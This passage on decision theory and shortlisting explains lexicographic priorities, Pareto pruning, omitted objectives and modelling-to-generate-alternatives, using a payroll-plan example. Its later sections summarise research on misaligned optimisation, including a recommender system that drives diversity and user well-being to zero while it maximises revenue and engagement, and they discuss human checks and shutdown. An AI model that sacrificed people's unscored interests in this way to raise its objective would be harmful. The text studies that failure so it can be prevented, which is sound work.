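Such counts depend on what qualifies as a lexicographic rule. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2007) reports that, in data on personal computers, two thirds of people used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard kind. Yee and colleagues also describe an experiment by Arndt Bröder in which 28 per cent of 40 people fitted a priority order. None fitted equal weights, and Bröder could not classify the other 72 per cent.

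For *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules* (Ding, Hauser and colleagues, 2010), 143 students in Hong Kong each wrote an email telling a friend how to choose a mobile phone for them. One asked for a camera "better with 3.0mp, but at least 2.0", which combines a minimum with a wish for more. Another set a minimum of one megapixel while saying that the camera wasn't important, so a minimum need not come from a top priority. Ding and colleagues report that in earlier research, non-compensatory rules, in which strengths can't make up for certain weaknesses, fitted half to two thirds of people better than additive ones. Most of those rules were minimum levels. This is a reason to expect more satisfy-then-maximise users than users with a strict priority, though we can't always tell the two apart from which phones people choose to consider.

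These studies can't establish that anyone would refuse every trade, because on a finite set of phones a strict priority and a sufficiently steep weight produce the same ranking. Phones also have features with only a few levels, which makes ties common, so we can't tell from the smartphone results what the same people would do with finely graded scores.

#### Refusals to trade

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they would not give up for any benefit, such as protecting natural forests. They found that people who hold such values often see them as moral obligations, and may care little whether an act does a lot of harm or a little.

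Environmental economists use surveys to ask people how much they would pay to protect nature. For *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (1995), Clive Spash and Nick Hanley surveyed students and members of the public. They concluded that many would not trade biodiversity for other goods, and argued that the sums people offer in such surveys therefore fail to measure what they would lose.

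A priority can hold over only part of the range. *Speech and Survival* (Barbara McNeil, Ralph Weichselbaum and Stephen Pauker, 1981) reports interviews with 37 healthy firefighters and executives about cancer of the larynx. Surgery gave a better chance of survival, but radiation preserved the voice. About 20 per cent would have chosen radiation, but when the expected survival was five years or less, hardly any would give up time to keep their speech. They put survival first up to some level and were willing to trade beyond it, so a system that learned their trade-off at long survival times would be wrong about their choices at short ones.

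### Whether refusals last

Many of these refusals weaken under questioning. In *Ethical Beliefs and Behaviour in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Hanley and Jennifer Milne (1996) found that almost everyone agreed that wildlife has a right to protection. About half still agreed if protection meant giving up money or jobs, and about a fifth if it meant giving up a quarter of their own income. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people sometimes abandoned an absolute value after trying to think of exceptions to it, and sometimes accepted trades when the harm was small or unlikely.

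The form of the question matters too. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described two road safety programmes. One would reduce annual casualties to 500 for $55 million and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same programmes without the $55 million figure and were asked what cost would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent named more than $55 million, so almost all of them would have preferred the cheaper programme at the actual price. People seem to let the more important attribute decide when they choose, even if they would accept a trade-off when asked to state one.

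Some apparent priorities are probably also shortcuts for getting through a long survey. Ding and colleagues note that a larger share of people fit non-compensatory rules when they have to evaluate more options. They also report that people who call a feature level unacceptable often later choose products that have it.

One can reply that a shortlist doesn't have to settle whether a refusal is absolute. If the firm wouldn't accept a hundred wrong payslips for any savings that the available plans offer, it makes no difference that it might accept them for a billion pounds. About a fifth of Hanley and Milne's respondents also held out at a heavy cost, and giving way under pressure doesn't show that the original judgement was mistaken. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (2007), Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin found that people with protected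 values were less sensitive to amounts than others in one procedure but more sensitive in another. Neither procedure obviously reveals what they really want.

The evidence supports assuming that a firm's stated priority holds among the available plans, and then testing it. A system could show the firm the best plan under that priority next to one that does slightly worse on the first concern and much better on the second. The firm's choice would be more informative than its general statement, and the test would add one plan to the shortlist.

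### Plans that are neither better nor worse

A person who refuses to trade one thing for another may think the two can't be ranked, rather than that one always comes first. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz observed that people who would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month may still take a job that separates them for as long. A strict priority misdescribes these people because they don't always value companionship above money. In Raz's account, they regard companionship and money as incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and the two aren't equal.

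His test for this uses a small improvement. Suppose the firm can't say whether A or B is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly faster version of A, with scores of (10, 2.1), would have to be better than B. But the firm may prefer the improved A to the original and still be unable to rank it against B. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give A and B the same utility, since neither is better, and the improved A would then have a higher utility than B.

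Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such options can still be comparable. She calls them *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, we can clearly compare Mozart with a very bad painter. We can also imagine a series of painters from that one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Since a slight improvement in one respect shouldn't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither is the better artist and they are not equally good. John Broome proposes instead that "better than" is vague in such cases. A simpler explanation is that one option is better and we don't know which.

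If the firm doesn't yet know what weight to use, more thought will give it a favourite. But if A and B are on a par, more thought won't produce one, and the firm has to choose for itself. A shortlist that shows only A would then take that choice away, even though no utility function the firm holds could show a loss.

Whether to keep C depends on the same question. Suppose the firm can accept any weight on savings from 0.3 to 0.7 and calls one plan better only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. C beats A at 0.3, by 5 to 4.4, but loses at 0.7, by 5 to 7.6. Against B the results are reversed, so neither A nor B is better than C. Yet linear pruning removes C, because at any single weight A or B scores higher. The firm can do without C if it will settle on one weight before it chooses, but if it leaves the weight open, it prefers no other plan to C and could reasonably pick it.

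Dominance ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a parent who ranks one option above another only if all the children agree, so any pair on which two children disagree stays unranked. A Pareto front applies the same rule with scores in place of children, so it doesn't assume a comparison that the person hasn't made.

### Pruning by declared priorities

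*Preference Elicitation in Prioritized Skyline Queries* (Denis Mindolin and Jan Chomicki, 2011) adds priorities to the Pareto front. Its *p-skyline* lets a person declare some scores more important than others and leave the rest equal. One plan beats another if it is better on at least one score and, for every score on which it is worse, better on a more important one. With no priorities, this rule is ordinary dominance, and with a complete ranking of the scores, it is lexicographic priority.

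Suppose the payroll plans also have an accuracy score, which is 99 for B and 100 for the others, and the firm puts accuracy above both savings and speed. The ordinary front contains A, B and C. In the p-skyline, A beats B because its lead in accuracy outweighs B's lead in speed, and C beats B for the same reason. A and C remain because they are equally accurate and neither is ahead on both of the other scores. Each declared priority adds comparisons and removes none, so it can shorten the list but never lengthen it. Anyone who prefers higher scores and shares the declared priorities will still find their favourite plan on the list.

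A loosely worded priority can remove the plan the firm wants. If the firm tells the system that speed comes first, the p-skyline on savings and speed contains only B. But if the firm meant that it wanted a speed of at least 5, it has lost C. Capping speed at 5 before applying the priority would leave only C. When many plans have finely graded scores, putting one attribute above all the others usually leaves a single plan, so the firm can't notice a mistake by looking at the list.

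Mindolin and Chomicki also tried to infer priorities from examples. The person marks some items as superior and others as inferior, and the system looks for priorities under which nothing beats the superior items and something beats each inferior one. They proved that deciding whether such priorities exist is NP-complete, but becomes tractable if people mark only superior items. This suits a shortlist, since a person who picks a few plans they like is already marking superior items.

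### Training with ranked rewards

The same idea can be applied when a system learns to generate plans. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) trained systems with several rewards in order of priority in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The learned policy should earn as much as possible of the first reward, then as much of the second as it can without giving up any of the first. They point out that this differs from maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another, because nobody has to know in advance how much of the first reward is attainable.

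One family of algorithms from Skalse and colleagues estimates, for each reward, how much every action will earn in the long run. In each state, it keeps the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a tolerance *τ* of the best, then those within *τ* of the best remaining action on the second reward, and so on. Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, provided among other things that *τ* is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions in the same state. They call this condition quite strong, because the gap generally can't be determined beforehand.

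The proven guarantee is weaker when the tolerance *τ* is larger. The final loss on the first reward is at most *τ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. With *τ* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.99, the policy could lose up to 10. If the first reward is at most 1 per step, its largest possible total is 100, so the policy could lose 10 per cent of that maximum on its top priority. The bound covers only the two highest priorities. The algorithms are guaranteed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but not to behave safely during it.

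Another family of methods improves the rewards in order of priority, keeping each higher-priority reward within a tolerance of the level it has reached. In practice, this amounts to training on a weighted sum whose weights change during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weights that would enforce the priority.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers rewards that matter only up to a set level, as speed does for the firm that chooses C. Thresholds make learning harder because standard methods choose the best action in a state without considering the reward the system has already earned. A system that has almost reached its threshold should act differently from one that has barely started, even in the same state. Earlier methods were mostly heuristics without guarantees. The paper proposes fixes for them and a method that adjusts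 the policy to improve a lower-priority reward without sacrificing higher-priority ones.

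## Concerns that no score records

A firm that prefers plan D because it could undo that plan may have ordinary tastes in savings and speed. It may want more of both, trade them off at a constant rate and have no strict priorities. Shortlisting can still discard D, because C dominates it and neither score reflects reversibility.

### Brill's argument

The engineer E. Downey Brill described this problem for public planning in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). Older planning models searched for the cheapest plan, while newer ones had several objectives and reported the Pareto front, which planners call the noninferior set. Brill thought people had often built both kinds hoping to get "the answer", and he considered this too optimistic. His argument about the newer models has five steps.

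1. Planning models leave out some elements that matter.
2. A model classes a plan as inferior when another plan dominates it on the objectives in the model.
3. Those two plans can differ on the elements that the model leaves out.
4. People may care more about that difference than about the differences the model measures.
5. The best plan may therefore be one that the model classes as inferior.

Step 2 is a definition and step 3 is hard to deny, so the argument depends on steps 1 and 4. In the payroll example, step 4 depends on how much the firm values being able to undo a plan. With equal weights on savings and speed, A and B each lead D by 2 points, so D is the firm's best plan if reversibility is worth more than 2 points to the firm. With a weight of 0.8 on savings, A leads D by 4.4 points, so reversibility would have to be worth more than 4.4. The conclusion is only that the best plan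 *may* be an inferior one. How much this matters in practice depends on how often people have concerns that no score records, and how many good plans shortlisting discards as a result.

*Brill ED (1979) Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (2009), a reader's summary of Brill's paper, adds that in Brill's view planners must identify all the objectives before they can tell inferior plans from noninferior ones. Brill also complained separately about "wavy indifference functions". An indifference curve joins plans that a person values equally. If the curves are wavy, several very different plans can each be better than everything close to them, so a search that improves a plan in small steps may stop at the wrong one, even if the model includes every concern.

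Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, accept that models leave some objectives unquantified, and they use a diet problem as an example. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest way to meet nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. His approximate answer was a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. The exact answer, which George Dantzig and a colleague calculated two years later, replaced the evaporated milk with beef liver. The model measured cost and nutrients but not whether anyone would want to eat the diet for long. Willis and Petraglia point out that people throw away food they dislike, so a school or prison that served such a diet could also miss the nutritional requirements. A missing concern can therefore make the recorded scores wrong as well as incomplete. For example, a payroll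 system that the staff refuse to use will not deliver its predicted savings.

### What omitting an attribute does to the front

Suppose a person cares about several attributes and the system scores all but one of them. The *full front* contains the plans that no other plan dominates when all the attributes are compared, and the *scored front* contains those that no other plan dominates when only the scored attributes are compared. If no two plans have identical scores, every plan on the scored front is also on the full front.

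1. Let plan *p* be on the scored front, and suppose that plan *q* dominates it on all the attributes.
2. Then *q* is at least as good as *p* on every scored attribute.
3. The two plans don't have identical scores, so *q* is strictly better on at least one scored attribute.
4. So *q* dominates *p* on the scored attributes, and *p* is not on the scored front after all.

Unless plans tie on every score, omitting an attribute can therefore remove plans from the front but cannot add any. It removes plans that another plan beats on the scores but not on the missing attribute, as C beats D. If an irreversible plan and a reversible one tie at (5, 5), both can be on the scored front, although the reversible one dominates once reversibility counts. This does little harm, since a person who sees both plans can discard the worse one.

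If the person wants more of every attribute, each plan on the scored front is a reasonable candidate even when judged by all of the person's concerns. Someone who reads the list will find no obvious mistakes, and so has no reason to suspect that better plans are missing.

### How many plans are lost

Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications*, studied how large the front is on average when scores are random and independent of each other. For two attributes the calculation is short. Sort 1,000 plans by savings, from highest to lowest. The tenth plan in this order is on the front only if it is faster than the nine before it. If speed is unrelated to savings, each of the ten is equally likely to be the fastest, so the probability is 1/10. Adding up the probabilities for all the plans gives the average size of the front:

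1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

With a third attribute, we can sort the plans by that attribute. The tenth plan is then on the front only if none of the nine before it beats it on both savings and speed. It must therefore belong to the two-attribute front of the first ten plans, which has 2.9 members on average, so the probability is 0.29. Adding these probabilities for all 1,000 plans gives an average front of 28.8 plans. Repeating this step gives the average for any number of attributes.

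| Attributes the person cares about | Average number of plans on the full front, out of 1,000 | Share of that front lost if the system omits one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 87% |
| 3 | 28.8 | 74% |
| 4 | 76.5 | 62% |
| 5 | 157.5 | 51% |
| 6 | 269.6 | 42% |

If the firm cares about three attributes and the system scores only two, pruning removes about three quarters of the plans that are undominated on the three attributes. The share removed grows with the number of plans generated. With 50,000 plans, about 66 are undominated on the three attributes and about 11 on the two scored ones, so pruning removes 83 per cent of the 66.

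A person's chance of losing their favourite plan differs from these shares because it depends on how much they care about the missing attribute. Someone who doesn't care about it at all loses nothing. If someone cares only about that attribute, the scores are unrelated to their choice, so their favourite has only a 0.75 per cent chance of being among the 7.5 plans on the scored front. For most people, the chance of losing their favourite is somewhere between these extremes.

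### Concerns that go with the scores or against them

A concern that no score records may well be related to the scores, though it is convenient to assume otherwise. Suppose that exactly 100 of the 1,000 payroll plans are reversible, and that savings and speed are unrelated. On average, 5.2 of the reversible plans are not dominated by another reversible plan. A firm that wanted a reversible plan, and more savings and speed, would find its favourite among those. How many of them survive when all 1,000 plans are pruned on savings and speed depends on which plans are reversible.

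| Which plans are reversible | Best reversible plans, on average | Number left after pruning on savings and speed |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 with the highest savings | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| A random 100 | 5.2 | 0.75 |
| The 100 with the lowest savings | 5.2 | 0.11 |

If reversible plans have the highest savings, only reversible plans can dominate other reversible plans, so the firm loses nothing by not scoring reversibility. If they have the lowest savings, about 90% of shortlists contain no reversible plan.

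The extremes are similar when the missing concern is a matter of degree. If it always rises when savings and speed rise, the scored front is the same as the full front. But if any plan that is better on both scores is worse on the missing concern, no plan dominates another on all three attributes. All 1,000 plans are then on the full front, and pruning removes more than 99 per cent of them.

High-scoring plans are likely to do worse on an unscored concern when a designer can raise a score by sacrificing that concern. For example, leaving out a fallback system saves money but makes a plan harder to reverse. High-scoring plans can also do well on an unscored concern if the same underlying quality improves both. A well-run university may have good teaching and helpful alumni, so an applicant who ranks universities only on teaching may still shortlist ones with helpful alumni.

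### How often people overlook what they care about

Replying to Brill that the firm should tell the system about reversibility assumes that people can list what matters to them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested whether they can.

In the first study, 84 MBA students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice, on a page with 19 blank lines. Then, on a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as location and the availability of electives, they ticked all those that mattered to them. Next they matched their own objectives to the ticked ones and ranked the ten most important. The results cover 62 students, because the other 22 filled in the forms incorrectly.

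These students had written down 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6 on the master list, and 7.6 of those matched nothing on their own lists. On average, each student had failed to write down four of their ten most important objectives. Ten per cent of the students had left out the objective they ranked first, and 71 per cent had left out at least one of their top five.

The students might have ranked their own ideas higher out of pride, or the new ones higher because they had just noticed them. So in the second study, executive MBA students circled their ten most important objectives and received them by email to rank about a week later. By then they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35 per cent had missed their most important objective. The objectives that people had missed had an average rank of 5.8 within the top ten, against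 5.1 for those they had written down.

In their third study, Bond and colleagues studied a real decision. First-year MBA students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult others. The students then rated each relevant objective from 1 to 9.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choice of MBA, already made | Choice of MBA, already made | Choice of internship, still open |
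| People in the results | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Matched to the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | Not reported |

In the third study, students gave an average rating of 6.8 to the objectives they had missed and 7.4 to those they had written down. They did not rate everything highly. Bond and colleagues also had every student rate an objective that only five had ticked, which got 4.7, and one about mentoring other employees that none had mentioned, which got 2.9.

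#### Effort and suggestion

The participants may not have tried very hard to write a full list. Bond and colleagues reasoned that, if so, those who wrote down the fewest objectives should have recognised the most afterwards. In the first study, the correlation between the number written and the number recognised was slightly positive, at 0.18, and not reliably different from zero. This test is fairly weak, because people inclined to write more objectives may also be inclined to tick more, which would hide an effect of low effort. The third study gives better evidence, since participants still missed about half of their objectives after a week of thinking time. Its sample was small, though, and consisted of student volunteers.

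Alternatively, the master list may have given people new concerns instead of reminding them of old ones. The ratings can't rule this out, because people can sincerely come to value something when they first read about it. This makes less difference to a shortlist than one might expect. If reading "can be reversed" on a master list is enough to make the firm care about reversibility, reading it in the description of plan D might do the same, but pruning removes D before the firm can read it.

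Bond and colleagues also think participants matched their objectives too generously. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts". Stricter matching would have increased the number of missed objectives.

#### The company case

One of the three researchers, Ralph Keeney, had met the same problem at Seagate, then the world's largest maker of disk drives. Seagate had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company with common objectives. In 1995 Keeney began compiling a full list of objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about objectives for customers, shareholders, society and others, and sent each of them a written list to correct or extend.

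The combined list had 39 specific objectives in eight categories. Each executive had named 14 of them on average, and only one had named more than half. Only one had named any objective that concerned society. When Keeney showed them the combined list, they agreed that it described what the company wanted to achieve.

The executives had time, expertise and prompting, so haste does not explain why they left out objectives. But the average of 64 per cent left out probably overstates how much each executive forgot. The list covered the aims of a whole company, and an executive in charge of sales may have left the objectives about product standards to colleagues. The case is better evidence that a planning system should not rely on what one representative of an organisation tells it than that each executive forgot so much.

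#### What this implies for scores

In the earlier survey by Liao and colleagues, most people said they had considered five attributes or fewer. Participants in the first two of Bond and colleagues' studies initially wrote down only slightly more, six or seven objectives. A system that scores plans from such lists would leave out about half of what the person later recognises as relevant.

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting an objective leads to worse decisions. Forgetting one would do no harm if all the options were equally good on it, or if it was closely correlated with the objectives people remembered. Their participants also faced only a handful of schools or internships. Someone who visits three schools may see a crowded lecture hall and remember that class size matters, but a firm can't be reminded by plans that a system has already deleted.

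Adding every forgotten concern to the scores would not be enough either, because the more completely the scores describe a person's concerns, the fewer plans dominance can rule out. If 1,000 plans had independent scores on fourteen attributes, roughly the number of objectives that Bond and colleagues' participants ticked, about 965 plans would be on the front. With scores on only seven of the fourteen, about 400 would be. Pruning would then remove about 600 plans, more than 560 of which would be on the front if all fourteen attributes were scored. Real attributes overlap, so the actual numbers would be less extreme.

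### Pruning compared with optimising

When a machine optimises, it looks for the plan with the highest score and carries it out. Leaving a concern out of the score is then more dangerous than in pruning, where a person still makes the final choice.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The machine keeps changing the world to improve its objective.

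Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so it would not have settled.

The paper illustrates the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The machine's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the machine moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four levels are 5. But the machine carries on until revenue and engagement are about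 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. A designer who checked only the early results would have concluded that the objective was working.

#### When the loss has no limit

In this example the loss is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss can grow without limit. Roughly, this requires that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its edges. If this holds, and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, the machine drives the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes its objective mentions. If it doesn't hold, the machine can pursue at least one incomplete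 objective without this happening.

The condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses, without limit, and the model meets some technical requirements. The theorem matters most for concerns with no natural floor, such as damage to health. Reversibility has a floor, since the worst case is a plan that can't be reversed at all.

If reversibility is unrelated to the scores, pruning a fixed pool discards most of the best reversible plans, but the plans it keeps are on average no less likely to be reversible than the rest. If a tenth of the pool is reversible, for example, then on average a tenth of the scored front is too. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, gives up attributes that its objective leaves out to gain more of those it includes. Pruning comes closer to this if the pool was itself produced by optimisation.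 A model trained to generate plans with high savings may learn to drop the fallback system, leaving few reversible plans before pruning begins.

#### The person's veto

A person choosing from a shortlist can also reject everything on it. In the earlier example, with equal weights and a 3-point penalty for irreversible plans, D is worth 4, A and B are worth 3, and C is worth 2. Suppose that keeping the old payroll system is worth 3.5. The firm would choose D if it saw all four plans. If it sees only the Pareto front of A, B and C, it keeps the old system and loses half a point because D was pruned. A machine that installed the plan with the highest scores would choose A or B, which is worse for the firm than keeping the old system.

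If the penalty for an irreversible plan is 30 points instead of 3, the machine's choice leaves the firm at −24, 28 points worse than D. A firm that chooses from the shortlist still keeps the old system and loses only half a point. In general, someone who can judge the plans correctly and refuse them all never ends up worse off than if they did nothing, so the most they can lose through pruning is the gain from the best plan.

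This protection depends on the person noticing the fault. A firm that sees only the savings and speed scores can't tell that plan A is irreversible, and will install it just as the machine would. Some faults appear only after a plan has been running for years, when it is too late for a veto to help.

#### Corrections along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways of limiting the damage. The machine can leave every unmentioned attribute as it is, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain, though they note that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Or the person can watch the results and change the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case even this fails, because a machine could do great damage for a tiny gain before the next check, and the only safe course would be to switch it off immediately. But if the machine never wastes resources and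 moves slowly enough, the person can keep improving the outcome by choosing, at each check, the attributes that then matter most. If the machine can also hold the unmentioned attributes fixed between checks, the process reaches the best feasible state.

This suggests treating a shortlist as one check among several. If a firm rejects every plan on its list because none is reversible, then reversibility is an attribute the scores left out, and the system can use it in the next round.

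#### How much an objective must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make an objective safe. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. A robot that acts with no knowledge of the world or its designer's wishes will probably fall over. An extremely capable robot that pursues an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, with far worse results. The paper defines a catastrophe as performance below a threshold between these two levels.

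Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about the designer's wishes:

information ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome. *D* is how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by *p* because the designer can't know which safe outcomes will be attainable, and so has to identify enough of them to cover the possibilities.

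The minimum number of bits can be small or enormous. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, and the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation is 0.001, then *D* is about 4 bits. If a particular outcome is attainable one time in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. But for an AI system that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

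The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement would probably remain huge, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. Many human concerns don't fit the assumption. For example, a firm that wants to be able to undo one plan will want to be able to undo the others, so a system could learn a good deal about thousands of plans from one extra yes-or-no score. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that designers face an impossible task, but it explains why a more capable machine needs a more complete objective.

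Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. However little information an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit, optimised at some strength, does better than acting in ignorance, provided that the best uninformed courses of action are not always equally good. As in the training formula for language models, the machine is penalised for departing from a starting distribution. The theorem does not give a way to find a suitable strength.

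Choosing from a finite pool limits optimisation too. Suppose a generator produces a disastrous plan with probability *q* each time it runs. If the system chooses among *N* generated plans, the probability that it picks a disastrous one is at most *Nq*, no matter how it chooses, because it can only pick a plan that is in the pool. With 50,000 plans and a *q* of one in a billion, that is at most one in 20,000. A machine that searches all possible plans for the highest score has no such limit.

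Limits on optimisation and a person's veto both protect against bad plans, but neither brings back a good plan that the system has removed. Suppose the old payroll system were worth 2.5 points to the firm instead of 3.5, and being irreversible again took 3 points off a plan's value. The firm would then accept A or B from the shortlist, because each is worth 3. It would be better off than before and have no reason to look further, although it could have had D, which is worth 4.

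## Keeping near-best but different plans

Brill's *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* also proposed a remedy for concerns that models omit, which was to use the models to generate alternatives for people to judge and to prompt new ideas. He and his colleagues at the University of Illinois developed this into *modelling to generate alternatives*, or MGA. An MGA search considers the *near-optimal set*, which contains every plan whose modelled score is within a stated margin of the best, even if another plan dominates it. The search picks a few plans from this set that differ as much as possible in the actions they involve.

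Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) argue in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives: The HSJ Approach* that a planning model often has many solutions that are nearly equal on the modelled issues but are drastically different courses of action. Some of them may be much better on issues the model leaves out because they are qualitative, nobody has thought of them, or the decision makers have not revealed them.

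When plans have similar scores, Cube keeps only one, while MGA keeps several so that the person can choose between them on other grounds.

### Hop, skip and jump

The best-known MGA algorithm is *hop, skip and jump*, described in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981). In the paper's models, a plan is a list of decisions, called *components*, such as where to build a treatment plant and how large to make it. The scores measure the results of these decisions. When cost is the only objective, the algorithm works as follows.

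1. Find the cheapest plan that meets all the constraints, and note its cost.
2. Add the extra cost that people would accept. The sum is the cost target.
3. List every component that the cheapest plan uses.
4. Among all the feasible plans within the cost target, find the one that uses the listed components least, measured by the sum of their quantities.
5. Add the new plan's components to the list and return to step 4. Stop when the search finds nothing new or there are enough plans.

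The algorithm can only work on plans that have components. Suppose the payroll plans are built like this, and the two scores are added with equal weight.

| Plan | Software | Who does the work | Switchover | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supplier 1 | Contractor | Overnight | 12 |
| B | Supplier 2 | Firm's staff | Overnight | 12 |
| C | Supplier 1 | Firm's staff | Gradual | 10 |
| D | Existing software, upgraded | Firm's staff | Gradual | 8 |

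The firm can undo plan D because its existing software stays in place. Higher totals are better, so the margin is measured down from the best total of 12. A margin of 35 per cent keeps every plan that totals at least 7.8, so all four plans stay.

Suppose the search starts with A, which ties with B. Plans B and C each share one component with A, and D shares none, so D comes second. Every component of C is already in A or D, but B uses a new supplier, so B comes third. These three plans cover all the components, and nothing in the search favors C over repeating an earlier plan. The shortlist is A, D and B.

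The second plan this firm sees is D, which pruning to the Pareto front always removes. But it may not see C, the best plan for a firm that judges each plan by its worse score. Among plans within the margin, hop, skip and jump chooses only by components, not scores, so it may miss a compromise that recombines components from earlier plans.

Water plans can differ in their locations, which are yes-or-no choices, and in their capacities, which are quantities. Adding the two kinds of difference together requires a common scale, and Chang and colleagues say it would be difficult to judge the relative importance of the two before looking at some alternatives. They suggest measuring difference with either kind alone.

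### How wide the margin should be

Plan C totals 10, 17 per cent below the best, and plan D totals 8, 33 per cent below. The next table shows which plans each margin admits, and how many it would admit on average from a large pool whose savings and speed scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Margin | Payroll plans admitted | Admitted from 1,000 random plans | Admitted from 50,000 random plans |
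|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A, B | 28 | 1,050 |
| 20% | A, B, C | 93 | 4,090 |
| 35% | A, B, C, D | 263 | 12,400 |

For a firm with equal weights, the margin is a cap on the regret ratio. Cube guarantees at least one plan under the cap for any buyer's weights, while MGA admits every plan under the cap for one setting of the weights. The number of admitted plans grows in proportion to the size of the pool, so producing a shortlist also requires the search for different plans.

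We can work out what margin would be safe. Suppose the firm's real value for a plan is its modelled score plus an amount for everything the scores leave out, and that this amount differs by at most *v* between any two plans. If a plan's score is more than *v* below the best, its advantage on the unscored concerns cannot make up the difference, so it is not the firm's favourite. The favourite is therefore always within a margin of

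*v* ÷ (best modelled score)

Plans A and B each average 6 on the two scores. If being able to undo a plan is worth 3 points to the firm and is the only unscored concern, a margin of 50 per cent is certain to include the firm's favourite. A margin of 10 per cent is certain to include it only if all the unscored concerns together are worth at most 0.6 points. A designer who sets the margin in advance therefore has to guess how much people care about unlisted concerns.

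The right margin depends on the weights too. If the firm gives savings a weight of 0.8, A scores 8.4 and D scores 4, so D is 52 per cent below the best. When there are several objectives, Chang and colleagues avoid weights by setting a target for each one. For the payroll plans, a target of 4 on both scores admits C and D but excludes A and B, which each score 2 on one attribute. A designer would have to lower both targets to 2 to admit all four.

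A percentage margin has the same weakness that Xiao and Li found in the regret ratio. If the system added 90 to every score, the totals would run from 188 to 192, and a 10 per cent margin would admit every plan. Cost has a natural zero, so a margin on cost is easier to interpret, but unavoidable costs can still distort it. If the cheapest plan costs 100 million pounds and 80 million of that is the same in every plan, a 10 per cent margin allows the part that varies to rise from 20 million to 30 million.

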